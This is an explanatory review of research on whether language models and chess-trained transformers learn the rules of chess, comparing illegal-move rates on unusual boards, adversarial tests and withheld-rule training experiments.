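| GPT-4o | May 2024 | None | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Lowest setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

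The GPT rows use the UCI answers because the paper's only breakdown of SAN results by GPT model and set is a chart. The last two rows use SAN. With 500 boards, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

The paper's main text swaps the figures in the last two rows, giving 51.6% for Claude and 72.0% for Gemini. According to its appendix, however, Claude's rate on random-placement boards falls from 72.0% to 54.3% when the 200 answers that ran into a length limit are excluded. The 54.3% fits only a starting rate of 72.0%, or 360 boards, because a rate of 51.6% would have fallen to about 20%.

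Every model made more illegal moves on random-move boards than on openings, and more still on random-placement boards, except that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made none on openings or random-move boards. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made four fifths fewer illegal moves than GPT-4o on openings, but on random-placement boards the rate fell only from 67.6% to 65.0%, which could be chance. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress slows where familiar examples are scarce, but the minimal setting switches off most of GPT-5's reasoning. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made about a fifth as many illegal moves on random-placement boards as it did with minimal reasoning.

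Pleiss and colleagues also measured move quality by the average drop in Stockfish's evaluation. They scored an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the same as being checkmated, so on random-placement boards this average mostly reflects how often the models moved illegally. Illegal moves accounted for 650 of the 838 centipawns that GPT-5 lost per board with minimal reasoning. When they excluded illegal moves, no model with little or no reasoning did better on these boards than a program that chose legal moves at random.

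Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine run for comparison, made no illegal moves, but its program generates the legal moves and the network only helps choose among them.

### Boards in check

The player to move is in check on 54.0% of the random-placement boards, 3.4% of the random-move boards and 0.4% of the openings. The share in ordinary games is about 7%, according to *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. Random-placement boards therefore test replies to check far more often than ordinary games do.

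In one of the paper's examples, White is in check and should move its king to b6, after which Black can't stop a white pawn on b7 from promoting. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn immediately, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured on d4 with a knight. Both moves are illegal because they leave White in check. GPT-4o answered b7g7, which would move the pawn five files sideways. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 played a legal knight capture that loses the game.

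Pleiss and colleagues report that, depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of illegal moves on randomly arranged boards came from positions in check. The SAN results for two of the models show that the two ends of this range should be interpreted very differently. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Illegal moves on 270 boards in check | Illegal moves on 230 other boards | Share of illegal moves made in check |
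|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 268 (99.3%) | 202 (87.8%) | 57% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 59 (21.9%) | 2 (0.9%) | 97% |

GPT-3.5 made 57% of its illegal moves on boards where it was in check, barely more than the 54% of all boards that were in check. It failed on nearly every board, so check made little difference. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made almost all of its illegal moves in check. If only 7% of the random boards were in check, as in ordinary games, and its error rates in and out of check stayed the same, GPT-5 would make an illegal move on about 2.3% of boards instead of 12.2%. GPT-3.5 would still make one on about 89%.

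A model that plays an illegal move while its king is in check hasn't always missed the check. GPT-4o's sideways pawn move, for example, would be illegal in any position.

Pleiss and colleagues argue that deciding whether a move is legal is a fixed procedure that is no harder on their random boards. But a model that ignores its king's safety will break the rules far more often when it is in check, and it could have had this weakness already without its score on openings being affected.

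Replying to check may also not be a single skill. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* describes a small chess network trained only on games without checks. The network was then trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. On new boards with a knight check, the share of its probability on legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. On boards where blocking was the only legal reply, that share fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, and it also fell slightly after the same amount of training on ordinary moves. If language models learn in a similar way, practice with checks common in games may not prepare them for the unusual ones that random placement produces.

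### What remains without check

Illegal-move rates still differ between the sets when every board in check is left out. GPT-4o's rate rises from 32.7% on random-move boards to 51.7% on random-placement boards, a gap far too large to be chance. Pleiss and colleagues report a rise for all their models, but for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning the rise is only from no illegal moves to two, and two errors would both fall on the random-placement boards by chance about one time in ten.

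A shortage of legal moves probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's rise. The random-placement boards average fewer legal moves than the random-move boards (19.75 against 31.21), but that average combines two very different groups, boards in check and boards not in check. If the boards in check have about four legal moves each, the others must average about 38. Even if the boards in check had ten each, the others would still average 31, about the same as the random-move boards.

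The sets differ in other ways that could matter. Each side has material worth about 25 pawns on the random-placement boards, compared with 39 at the start of a game. With fewer pieces in the way, rooks, bishops and queens can move farther, so there are more squares to check for obstacles, more pins and more attacked squares around the kings. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effects of such differences.

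The random-move boards are better evidence on this point because they have nearly all their pieces, very few checks and slightly more legal moves than the openings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made illegal moves on 21.0% of them, compared with 3.0% of the openings, and Gemini's rate rose from 0.2% to 8.2%. Neither checks nor missing pieces can explain much of these increases. A model can repeat a well-known reply to a famous opening without working out where the pieces are, but it can't do this after ten random moves by each side.

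### Answers that are not moves

A model may fail to give a legal move for reasons unrelated to chess. Of Claude's 1,500 answers, 14.4% contained no readable move, compared with less than 1% of each other model's answers.

Nearly all of Claude's unreadable answers were unreadable because they reached the length limit. Anthropic's interface requires such a limit, and Pleiss and colleagues set it at 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Claude reached it 201 times, on 200 random-placement boards, one random-move board and no openings. Each time, it had begun to reason about the position in prose, although the prompt demanded only the structured answer. Its complete answers with a legal move had a median length of 119 tokens.

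Pleiss and colleagues count a cut-off answer as a failure unless it contains a legal move, because the model ignored the instructions. That is a fair way to score how well a model follows a prompt, but it makes Claude's 72.0% failure rate a poor estimate of how often it breaks the rules of chess. Of the 300 answers that weren't cut off, 163 (54.3%) failed. Had the other 200 been completed, the overall failure rate would have been between 32.6%, if all of them gave a legal move, and 72.6%, if none did. The length limit could explain all of Claude's apparent disadvantage against Gemini on these boards.

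Notation matters less, but it does shift the results. Averaged over all 1,500 boards, the illegal-move rates are:

| Model | Move in SAN | Move in UCI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 41.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 33.8% | 29.7% |

The two newer models may do better in UCI because of the order of the fields. The prompt puts the UCI move first, and a language model generates its answer from left to right, so it has usually chosen a move before it writes the SAN version and can then make a mistake in translating it. The justification comes last, too late to help with either. GPT-3.5 did better in SAN, perhaps because game records and chess books mostly use that notation.

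The published averages imply that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed on about 70% of random-placement boards in SAN. Comparing its 65.0% failure rate in UCI with Gemini's 51.6% in SAN therefore somewhat understates the gap between them.

### Reading a FEN line

All the models had to work out the board from FEN. If the eighth rank is `3r4`, a model that misreads the 3 as a 2 will place the rook on c8 instead of d8, and may then propose a move that is legal on the misread board but illegal on the actual one. This is scored the same as an error from not knowing how a rook moves.

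Tokenization may contribute to illegal moves on unusual boards. Language models process text as tokens, and common strings get longer ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the FEN of a familiar opening may break into a few familiar tokens, while the FEN of a random board breaks into many small, rare ones. They didn't test other ways of describing the board. They treat dependence on familiar tokens as further evidence that a model relies on familiar patterns. That is reasonable when measuring reliability, but testing whether a model has learned the rules requires separating reading the board from choosing a move. An experiment could do this by first asking each model to list the piece on every square, then scoring legality only where the list is right.

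### The effect of reasoning

Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's rate of illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4% on random-placement boards, and to zero on openings and random-move boards. GPT-5 used more tokens on less familiar boards, averaging 3,426 on openings, 11,800 on random-move boards and 16,953 on random-placement boards.

Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless argue that reasoning in its current form mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. They divide the percentage reduction in centipawn loss by the number of reasoning tokens, and find a gain of 22.6% per 1,000 tokens on openings but only 3.8% on random placement. This measure can't support their argument, because the reduction can't exceed 100%, so positions that take more tokens to work out get lower scores however good the reasoning is. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly on every random-placement board, the gain would have been only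 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

The drop to 12.4% is better evidence about GPT-5's knowledge of the rules. GPT-5 could hardly have memorized answers for random boards, so it must have contained enough knowledge of the rules to find a legal move on most of them, even though it usually failed to apply that knowledge when it answered quickly. Asking a model to explain itself differs from letting it reason. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that prompts asking for calculation or teaching made the models' explanations much longer without making their moves consistently more legal. The two best hosted models in that study, GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2, gave legal moves about half the time.

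Pleiss and colleagues expect people who know the rules to play more slowly on strange boards but not to make more illegal moves. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in which experts and novices had to detect double checks with the pieces shown as either the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed players down, but error rates stayed below 1% for both groups. The experiment changed only how the pieces looked and asked only about checks, so it doesn't show how often people would choose an illegal move on a random board with three long-range attackers near the king. Pleiss and colleagues list testing people on the boards from their study as future work.

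### Language models trained on chess

Training a language model on chess positions can make illegal moves rare, at least on boards like those it trained on. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) built KinGPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters that reads a FEN line one character at a time. He trained three versions on different sets of positions and best moves, then tested them and larger models on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. These are ordinary Lichess positions, not random or illegal ones.

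| Model | Parameters | Chess training | Legal-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 25 million | 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles | 99.5% |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 25 million | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 98.5% |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 25 million | 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games against itself | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | Games, puzzles, annotations and chess websites | 83.7% |
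| ChessGPT-Chat | 3 billion | As above, tuned for conversation | 76.3% |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | No special training | 19.3% |
| OpenLLaMa | 3 billion | No special training | 5.5% |

ChessGPT is RedPajama with further training on chess, which raised its rate of legal moves on randomly arranged boards from 19.3% to 83.7%. KinGPT did even better with less than a hundredth of the parameters, because it had trained on millions of boards like those in the test.

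Tang attributes KinGPT-Beaver's failure to the kind of positions it was trained on. But it was also trained on 244 times fewer positions than KinGPT-Woodpecker, and by a rough count it went through each one thousands of times, which encourages a network to memorise its examples. A fair comparison would require training a version on 54,681 puzzle positions. If that version also failed, the small number of positions would explain the failure.

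Small changes to the prompt had large and inconsistent effects. When Tang added a sentence giving the position's evaluation, such as checkmate in two moves, OpenLLaMa's legal-move rate rose from 5.5% to 20.0% and RedPajama's fell from 19.3% to 3.1%. Pleiss and colleagues used a single prompt throughout, so their results also warrant caution.

Tang also had a program reject RedPajama's illegal moves and prompt it again, up to ten times, which raised its rate of legal moves to 95.3%. Ten attempts without this feedback gave only 50.8%. But the program's reply to an illegal move listed every legal one, so RedPajama could succeed by copying from the list.

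Chess training doesn't always lead to a high rate of legal moves. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a language model that had learned to imitate chess answers moved legally on 38% of 100 test positions. A later version, after reinforcement learning (training by reward), moved legally on 61%. With so few positions, the later version's true rate could be from about 51% to 70%.

### Why the chess transformer's rates are so much higher

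The 270-million-parameter network of Mészáros and colleagues chose a legal move on at least 90% of the boards in every set. Part of the reason must be that it was trained on over half a billion boards, each paired with a legal move. A general language model's training data includes chess only occasionally, often as a list of moves without a FEN line. KinGPT's results suggest that this difference in training data matters more than model size or the use of text.

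The network's input and output formats also made its task easier. It didn't have to count empty squares to read the board, and because it chose from a fixed list of moves, it couldn't run out of space, leave its answer unfinished or mistranslate its move into another notation.

The most important difference is in the boards. White is never in check on Knights&Rooks, and the shuffled starts always allow 16 pawn moves, whereas more than half the players on the random-placement boards are in check. The chess network might do much worse on random-placement boards than on its own test sets, and GPT-4o might do much better on Knights&Rooks than on random placement. Nobody seems to have run either test. Pleiss and colleagues propose giving their random boards to the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues, but those networks would first have to be allowed to choose illegal moves.

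*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tested chess networks that read games as lists of moves. Their opponents chose legal moves intended to provoke an illegal reply. The opponents succeeded significantly more often when games began with 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves by each player, and their success rate rose with the number of random moves.

### Models released later in 2026

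The newest model that Pleiss and colleagues tested came out in February 2026, and there appear to be no published results on randomly arranged boards for later models, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. The rates above may therefore be out of date. They also don't show the best that Gemini or Claude could do, since both ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

Newer results come from whole games. In *Game Arena* (2026), a competition between language models, each model receives the FEN line and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and can try again after an illegal move. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a model forfeits the game after four failed attempts at the same position. These retries hide many errors, since a model that gave an illegal move 65% of the time would fail four times in a row on only about 18% of positions if its attempts were independent.

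*ChessBench* (2026), an AI-written summary of a leaderboard in July 2026, lists scores for newer models. (The leaderboard is not the Google DeepMind data set of the same name.) Each score is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without any illegal move. GPT-5.5 scored 0.890, so at most 11% of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, so at most 24% of its games did. These scores are weak evidence about randomly arranged boards, because an AI wrote the summary and because positions from whole games contain far fewer checks.

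## Does a high legal-move rate show that the rules were learned?

The chess transformer of Mészáros and colleagues made legal moves on 99.6% of puzzles with surplus pieces and on about 97% of the other boards withheld from its training. General-purpose language models did far worse on randomly arranged boards. A model that breaks the rules on most boards isn't applying them reliably, even if it knows them. A high legal-move rate is harder to interpret than a low one, because networks that work in very different ways could all reach it.

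### Evidence from artificial languages

Mészáros and colleagues attribute their result to compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. They cite earlier work in which transformers did something similar with strings of letters and brackets.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One of them contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Every string in it must have as many a's as b's, and all the a's must come first. The researchers trained networks only on strings that obey both rules, then asked them to continue the string bbaab. No continuation can put all the a's first, but adding one a makes the numbers equal. The researchers use the term rule extrapolation for what a network does if it adds that a and stops, because it still follows the counting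 rule after the ordering rule has been broken.

They tested six languages and five types of network, training each network five times from different random starting points. The table shows how often the transformer obeyed the rule that it could still keep:

| Example string | Rule tested | Familiar prompts | Prompts that break the other rule | Random guessing on those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
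| baab | Even number of a's | 39.3% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| bbaa | Even number of a's | 15.8% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| aabb | As many a's as b's | 100% | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| aabbcc | Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 100% | 18.7% | 0.3% |
| ([]()) | Square brackets pair up and nest | 97.4% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
| ([)] | Square brackets pair up | 100% | 98.0% | 12.7% |

Transformers can therefore apply a rule beyond their training data, and with brackets they almost always did. But they scored below random guessing on both languages that require an even number of a's, including on familiar prompts. The researchers suggest that transformers struggle to tell odd from even. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, scored 86.2% and 100% on the rule-breaking prompts in those two languages. All these figures are the highest accuracies the researchers recorded, so they overstate how well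 each network typically did.

A perfect score on familiar strings was a poor guide to performance on the others. The transformer scored 100% on three of the languages, but 65.7%, 18.7% and 98.0% once the prompts broke a rule. The chess transformer's 100% on familiar boards is no better a guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones. Results also varied between training runs. The standard deviation over five runs was 16 percentage points for strings like aabb and 46 for strings like baab, while the chess figures come from a single run.

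The language experiments had an equivalent of the policy that always plays d2d4. A very simple linear network scored 27.5% on the rule-breaking prompts for aabb by ending every string immediately, presumably because that share of the prompts already had equal numbers of a's and b's. Mamba, a modern alternative to the transformer, scored 29.6%, which is almost twice the rate of random guessing but barely better than adding nothing.

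The comparison with chess is looser than the shared term suggests, because each difficult prompt in the language experiments breaks one of the two rules, while a board with three white queens that came from promotion breaks none. An unreachable position is a closer match, but the chess evidence there is weaker, because the network mostly advanced pawns on the shuffled starts and many of the boards crowded with knights and rooks could arise in a game.

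### Why a learner might prefer the general rule

Training data can't settle how a network should behave on boards that the data leaves out. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues therefore describe an ideal learner that considers every possible explanation of its data and favors the simplest ones. It predicts the next symbol x after a prompt as a weighted average over explanations p_i:

P(x | prompt, data) = Σ w_i p_i(x | prompt)

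Each explanation starts with a weight of 2^(−K_i), where K_i is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The learner then adjusts each weight according to how well the explanation predicted the training data. The weights of explanations that fit the data equally well keep their initial ratio, so each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's influence on unfamiliar prompts.

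In chess, a preference for shorter programs favors the general rule. A program that slides a queen along a line until something blocks it is shorter than the same program with an exception for boards that have a second queen, and shorter than a list of queen moves for every square. That preference alone would probably lead an ideal learner to handle three queens correctly.

Nobody can compute K_i in general, so the theory describes what a learner should do, not how transformers work. In support of the theory, the researchers report that their transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later to make the numbers equal. They expected this order because the first rule is simpler. But training adjusts a network with a fixed layout, and the solution easiest to reach in that layout may not have the shortest program.

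### A network built from local habits

Researchers have examined the internals of a network trained on Othello, a simpler board game, and found something closer to the long list. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from sequences of random legal moves.

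*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by Adam Karvonen and three other researchers, counts 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Over 60,000 boards, the researchers found 610 neurons that each almost perfectly detected a small group of arrangements that make the same move legal. Three of the eight layers contained such neurons for 75.2% of all the arrangements.

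When the researchers switched off these neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, while the probabilities for other squares hardly changed. Because the effect is small, other parts of the network must also contribute to the decision.

Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves, according to a measurement the researchers cite, yet some of the network's heuristics are wrong. One of them marks three squares in a row as the opponent's when a disc lands at the end of the row and the next two squares are occupied, whoever owns the discs there. Later layers usually correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on many independent heuristics, but they couldn't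 rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure.

A chess network could work the same way, with separate habits for a queen on a1, a queen on b1 and so on. Counting one habit for each combination of piece, starting square and destination gives:

| Piece | Habits needed for one colour |
|---|---|
| King | 420 |
| Queen | 1,456 |
| Rook | 896 |
| Bishop | 560 |
| Knight | 336 |
| Pawn | 140 |
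| Total | 3,808 |

A list of every move each type of piece can make, recorded by start and end square, needs 7,616 entries for both colours together, leaving out castling. A network with 270 million parameters has about 35,000 for each entry. Adding surplus pieces to a position can expose a network that keeps one slot for each piece, but not one that stores this complete list.

The list ignores the king, so it gives only pseudo-legal moves. But a network could also learn pins case by case. For each colour, there are 2,576 ways to place a king, a pinned piece and an attacker in that order on one line. Some are common in games and others are very rare, so a network that learned them one by one would probably have gaps among the rare ones. The chess transformer's four illegal moves on withheld puzzles all involved pinned pieces, but four are too few to show whether the pins were rare ones.

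Readers of the Othello report questioned whether habits and rules are opposites. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a transformer ran these checks all at once, they would look like many unrelated habits, even if a short description could generate all of them. Another reader doubted that a shared rule would require less computation in a transformer, since the network would still have to apply it separately at every square.

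These are good reasons not to infer from local detectors that a policy doesn't know the rules. They suggest looking for gaps in what the detectors cover instead. A list of detectors that follows from a general rule should cover cases missing from the training data, while one built up from examples should fail where the examples were rare or missing.

### High scores from a wrong model

Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that testing only single next moves can miss such gaps. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, by András Balogh and Márk Jelasity, summarises their argument that even a completely wrong model of a game may predict next moves very accurately, and that researchers should therefore compare longer sequences.

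Suppose White brings the king's knight to f3, moves the rook from h1 to g1 and back, and returns the knight to g1, while Black moves a knight out and back twice. All the pieces are on their starting squares again, but White has lost the right to castle kingside because the rook has moved. White has the same 20 legal moves as at the start of a game, so testing a network's next move won't reveal whether it tracks the lost castling right. A mistake can appear only after the bishop and knight have left the squares between the king and the rook, when castling would otherwise be possible.

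A test of sequences can detect this by comparing histories. If two histories lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, some continuation should be legal after only one of them, and the network should treat it differently in the two cases. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks they examined failed tests of this kind.

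Their method needs a probability cut-off, such as 1%, to define which moves a network "allows", because the network gives every move some probability. The result can depend on where the researchers set the cut-off. Balogh and Jelasity avoided using one by looking for sequences of legal moves after which a network's chosen reply is illegal.

The castling example doesn't apply directly to the chess transformer, because its FEN input states the castling rights. But the general argument still applies. For example, always playing d2d4 gives a perfect legal-move rate on the shuffled starts.

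### Playing to provoke an illegal reply

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The networks received lists of moves but never a board. On new games, those trained on the three largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. One of them, trained to predict the next symbol in the move lists of 16 million human games on Lichess, chose legal moves 99.85% of the time.

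Balogh and Jelasity then had a program play White against each network. At every turn, the program tries out all its legal moves. For each one, it finds the illegal reply to which the network would give the most probability, and it plays the move for which that probability is highest:

chosen move = argmax over legal a of [max over illegal b of M(b | s, a)]

Here s is the game so far, and M(b | s, a) is the probability that the network gives to reply b after White plays a. Suppose White has three possible moves, after which the network's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.1%, 2% and 12% respectively. The program plays the third move. If the network still chooses a legal reply, the program repeats the search on its next turn. White plays only legal moves, so every position the network has to reply to is legal.

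The table compares this search with simpler opponents, all playing the Lichess network. The ordinary openings come from the network's training games, and the other openings are random legal moves. The two approximate figures are calculated from published differences.

| How White chooses its moves | Ordinary opening | 20 random half-moves | 40 random half-moves | 60 random half-moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
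| Searches for an illegal reply | About 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Plays at random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Plays the legal move the network finds least likely | About 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Plays the legal move the network finds most likely | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

Each figure is the share of games, out of 1,000, in which the network failed. A network is sound if it always replies to a legal sequence of moves with a legal move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that none of their 24 networks is sound.

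A rate of 99.85% and a failure in 39% of games are compatible because they answer different questions. The first is an average over typical games, so it predicts how often the network will break the rules in similar games. The search looks for the worst case among the positions it can reach, and a single failure is enough to show that the network isn't sound. With 30 legal moves per turn, the program examines about 600 possible positions in 20 turns. If the network replied illegally on 0.15% of them, independently, the chance of at least one illegal reply among the 600 would be:

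1 − 0.9985^600 = 59%

A search for positions that cause illegal moves can often succeed even against a network whose errors are rare and have no pattern. Predicting whether the network will finish an ordinary game legally requires its average legal-move rate. A worst-case search is more useful for finding rules the network hasn't learned, or when an opponent has a reason to cause an error.

The random opponent provides better evidence that unfamiliar games make errors more common, because it doesn't search for errors. Its success rate rose from 10.7% after ordinary openings to 49.5% after 60 random half-moves. Games lasted an average of about 50 half-moves after the ordinary openings, or about 25 replies by the network, so the network failed on roughly 0.5% of its replies. If games lasted about as long after the random openings, it failed on roughly 2.7%.

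Part of that rise could be due to the length of the openings. The ordinary openings were apparently ten half-moves long, much shorter than the random ones, and a network that tracks the board from a list of moves has more chances to lose track of a piece when the list is longer. Testing the network on openings of 60 half-moves from ordinary games would separate the effect of length from the effect of random play.

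Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network looks reliable in ordinary games because it gives most of its probability to a few strong moves, which tend to lead to positions like those in its training games. Random openings remove this advantage because they tend to lead to positions less like those games.

### Failures that are not about how pieces move

White can succeed without the network making an illegal move, because Balogh and Jelasity also count a game as failed if the network wrongly predicts that it has ended. About 70% of the Lichess training games end early, usually because a player resigns, so the network has learned that a game can stop at almost any time.

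This matters most when White plays the moves to which the network assigns the highest probability. Against that opponent, after ordinary openings, the network wrongly ended 21.2% of the games and made an illegal move in 3.0%. These add up to 24.2%, which is less than the 28.7% in the table. Against most other opponents, including the program that searches for illegal replies, illegal moves were the main cause of failure.

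The same problem affects another of their results. When the Lichess network played both sides, 42.7% of its games failed, slightly more than when the program searched for illegal replies. White's errors counted too, so the network had twice as many moves where it could fail, and many of the failures may have been false endings.

Other networks failed because of the length of the game. Balogh and Jelasity trained one of them on the same Lichess games but taught it to spread its probability evenly over all legal choices. It moved legally 99.98% of the time on new games but still failed in 91.4% of games against the random opponent. Those games lasted about 142 half-moves on average, including the opening. No training game was longer than 150 half-moves, and they found that many networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point.

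The rules of chess don't change after 150 half-moves, so a network that applied them to a board would play as it did before. The failure is good evidence that these networks depend partly on the move number, as some of Othello-GPT's neurons do, but much weaker evidence that they haven't learned how a bishop moves.

The errors also varied with the training data. Networks trained on random games made errors mainly on king moves, while those trained to predict moves from large collections of real games made errors mainly on pawn moves. If every network had learned the same general rules and made only a few random mistakes, their errors would probably be more alike.

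The network's design doesn't seem to be the main cause. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a newer type of transformer, and the search succeeded in 65.9% of games against the version trained on Lichess games.

These results don't carry over directly to a network that reads boards, because a network that reads move lists can lose track of a piece and then apply the right rule to the wrong board. The chess transformer reads the board itself, so it can't make that mistake. A researcher could search for its weaknesses more directly by editing a FEN line one piece at a time and keeping each edit that increases the probability of an illegal move. On withheld boards, this would show whether the errors behind its 97% legal-move rate are scattered or mostly break the same rule.

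### Training without replies to check

Removing boards with surplus pieces leaves every rule of movement in the training data. Mark Marosi and Peter Antal describe a harder test in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (November 2026). They removed an entire use of a rule, namely how to respond when the king is in check.

They did this in two ways. Some networks were given games that contained checks but were not trained on the replies. The earlier results for boards in check came from these networks. Others were trained only on games without checks, about one game in eleven, so every board in check is a withheld position for them.

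Marosi and Antal tested the second group at the first check of 1,704 new games, and compared them with networks that had trained on all kinds of games:

| Parameters | Legal probability mass, trained without checks | Legal probability mass, trained on all games | Correct on both boards of a pair, trained without checks | Correct on both boards of a pair, trained on all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
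| 9.7 million | 45.3% | 84.7% | 64.6% | 93.3% |
| 24 million | 47.7% | 88.7% | 69.7% | 96.0% |
| 64 million | 50.7% | 90.8% | 74.9% | 97.2% |
| 163 million | 51.8% | 90.3% | 77.5% | 96.9% |

The networks that had never trained on a check put only about half their probability on legal replies. Larger networks did slightly better, but the gap between the two kinds of training stayed at about 40 percentage points.

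The last two columns show that they had still learned something about check. Each pair consists of two boards on which the same piece could make the same two quiet moves if check were ignored. On one board only the first move answers the check, and on the other only the second does. A network that always prefers the same move can't be right on both boards, and one that chooses at random would be right on both 25% of the time. The networks trained without checks were right on both in 65% to 78% of pairs. When Marosi and Antal used each game in only one pair, the range was 57% to 72%.

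The networks could learn this because the rule behind check also restricts pinned pieces and king moves, and the training games contained many positions where those restrictions mattered. Marosi and Antal tested this explanation with networks of the first kind, which read checks but didn't train on the replies. They also removed training on other positions where a move could expose the king. Their estimate of how much the remaining data taught the network about check fell by 63%, compared with 33% and 19% when they instead removed training on either of two random sets of positions.

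The networks had therefore only partly connected the different uses of the rule, and general improvement at chess didn't complete the connection. At two stages of training, Marosi and Antal measured the odds of a legal reply against one that leaves the king attacked. Between those stages, the odds grew fivefold for a network that trained on replies to check, but only 1.5-fold for one that didn't.

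The partial knowledge made the missing part much easier to learn. When Marosi and Antal restored the replies, the most advanced networks reached a legal probability mass of 60% with less than 1% of the training data a new network needed, or 3% to 7.5% if the steps for restarting training are included. As a control, they replaced each correct reply with a different move according to a fixed scheme. A new network learned this scrambled rule as easily as the real one, but the partly trained networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it. Their advantage was therefore mostly specific to the real rule.

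Even so, a model that practices one kind of reply doesn't learn every other kind. Practice with knight checks, which contains no blocks, didn't help on boards where every legal reply was a block, but it raised the legal probability mass from 44% to 58% on boards where a block was one of several legal replies. These results come from one training run for each kind of practice.

### Withheld rules and withheld piece counts

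Removing boards with surplus pieces lowered the chess transformer's legal-move rate on puzzles by 0.4 percentage points. Removing checks lowered the legal probability mass of Marosi and Antal's networks by about 40 points. The two figures measure different things, and the networks differ in size, training data and input format, so the exact ratio between the figures isn't very informative. But such a large gap probably reflects a real difference in what the researchers removed.

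A network that predicts legal moves from the pieces around them will do well in positions with extra pieces, such as a second queen, because the usual local patterns still hold. It will do badly when the king is in check, since a rook on the far side of the board can make an otherwise normal knight move illegal.

The high rates on withheld boards show that the chess transformer doesn't need familiar piece counts to find a legal move, but not how it would handle a rule, or a use of a rule, that was missing from its training. Removing both surplus pieces and checks from the same network's training data would allow a direct comparison, but nobody seems to have done this. It would be fairly easy with ChessBench, because each board is a separate training example and researchers could drop the boards in check without discarding whole games.

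### Observations that could tell rules from habits

Results for each rule would be more informative than one overall rate. A researcher could report separately how often a network moves a rook through another piece, lands on a piece of its own colour, moves a pinned piece or puts its king on an attacked square. Each figure should cover only boards where that mistake is possible and would be a good move if it were legal. Otherwise, thousands of easy boards can hide a rule that the network hasn't learned.

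The researcher could then compare the errors with the training data, which requires no new training. For pins, a program can count how often each of the 2,576 placements of king, pinned piece and attacker occurred in training. If the network has one general rule for pins, its error rate should be about the same for rare placements as for common ones. If it learned each placement separately, most of the errors should occur in the rare ones.

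Pairs of boards test whether a network's choice depends on the fact that makes a move legal. Here is a pair with surplus queens, with White to move on both:

`3r2k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/QQQ1K3`

`5rk1/8/8/8/8/8/8/QQQ1K3`

On the first board, the black rook attacks d1, so the king can move to f1 but not to d1. On the second, the rook attacks f1, so the king can move to d1 but not to f1. A network that follows the rule should rank a different king move higher on each board. White has much better queen moves on both boards, so a good set of pairs would have each king move be the strongest move on the board where it is legal.

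The most demanding test is to withhold part of a rule. Researchers could remove every training board on which a bishop or queen pins a piece along a diagonal, and leave those with pins along files and ranks. A second network would train on the same number of boards, with the removed boards chosen at random. Both networks would then be tested on boards with diagonal pins. If they made illegal moves with pinned pieces equally often, the first must have extended what it learned from files and ranks. If the first did no better than a policy that ignores pins, it had learned pins along files and ranks as separate cases.

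The result could also fall in between, as it did with check. In that case, the researchers could restore the missing boards a few at a time and measure how quickly the network learns from them, with a scrambled version of the rule as a control. They would also need to train each network several times, because the runs on formal languages differed so much that a single success or failure could be due to the starting point.

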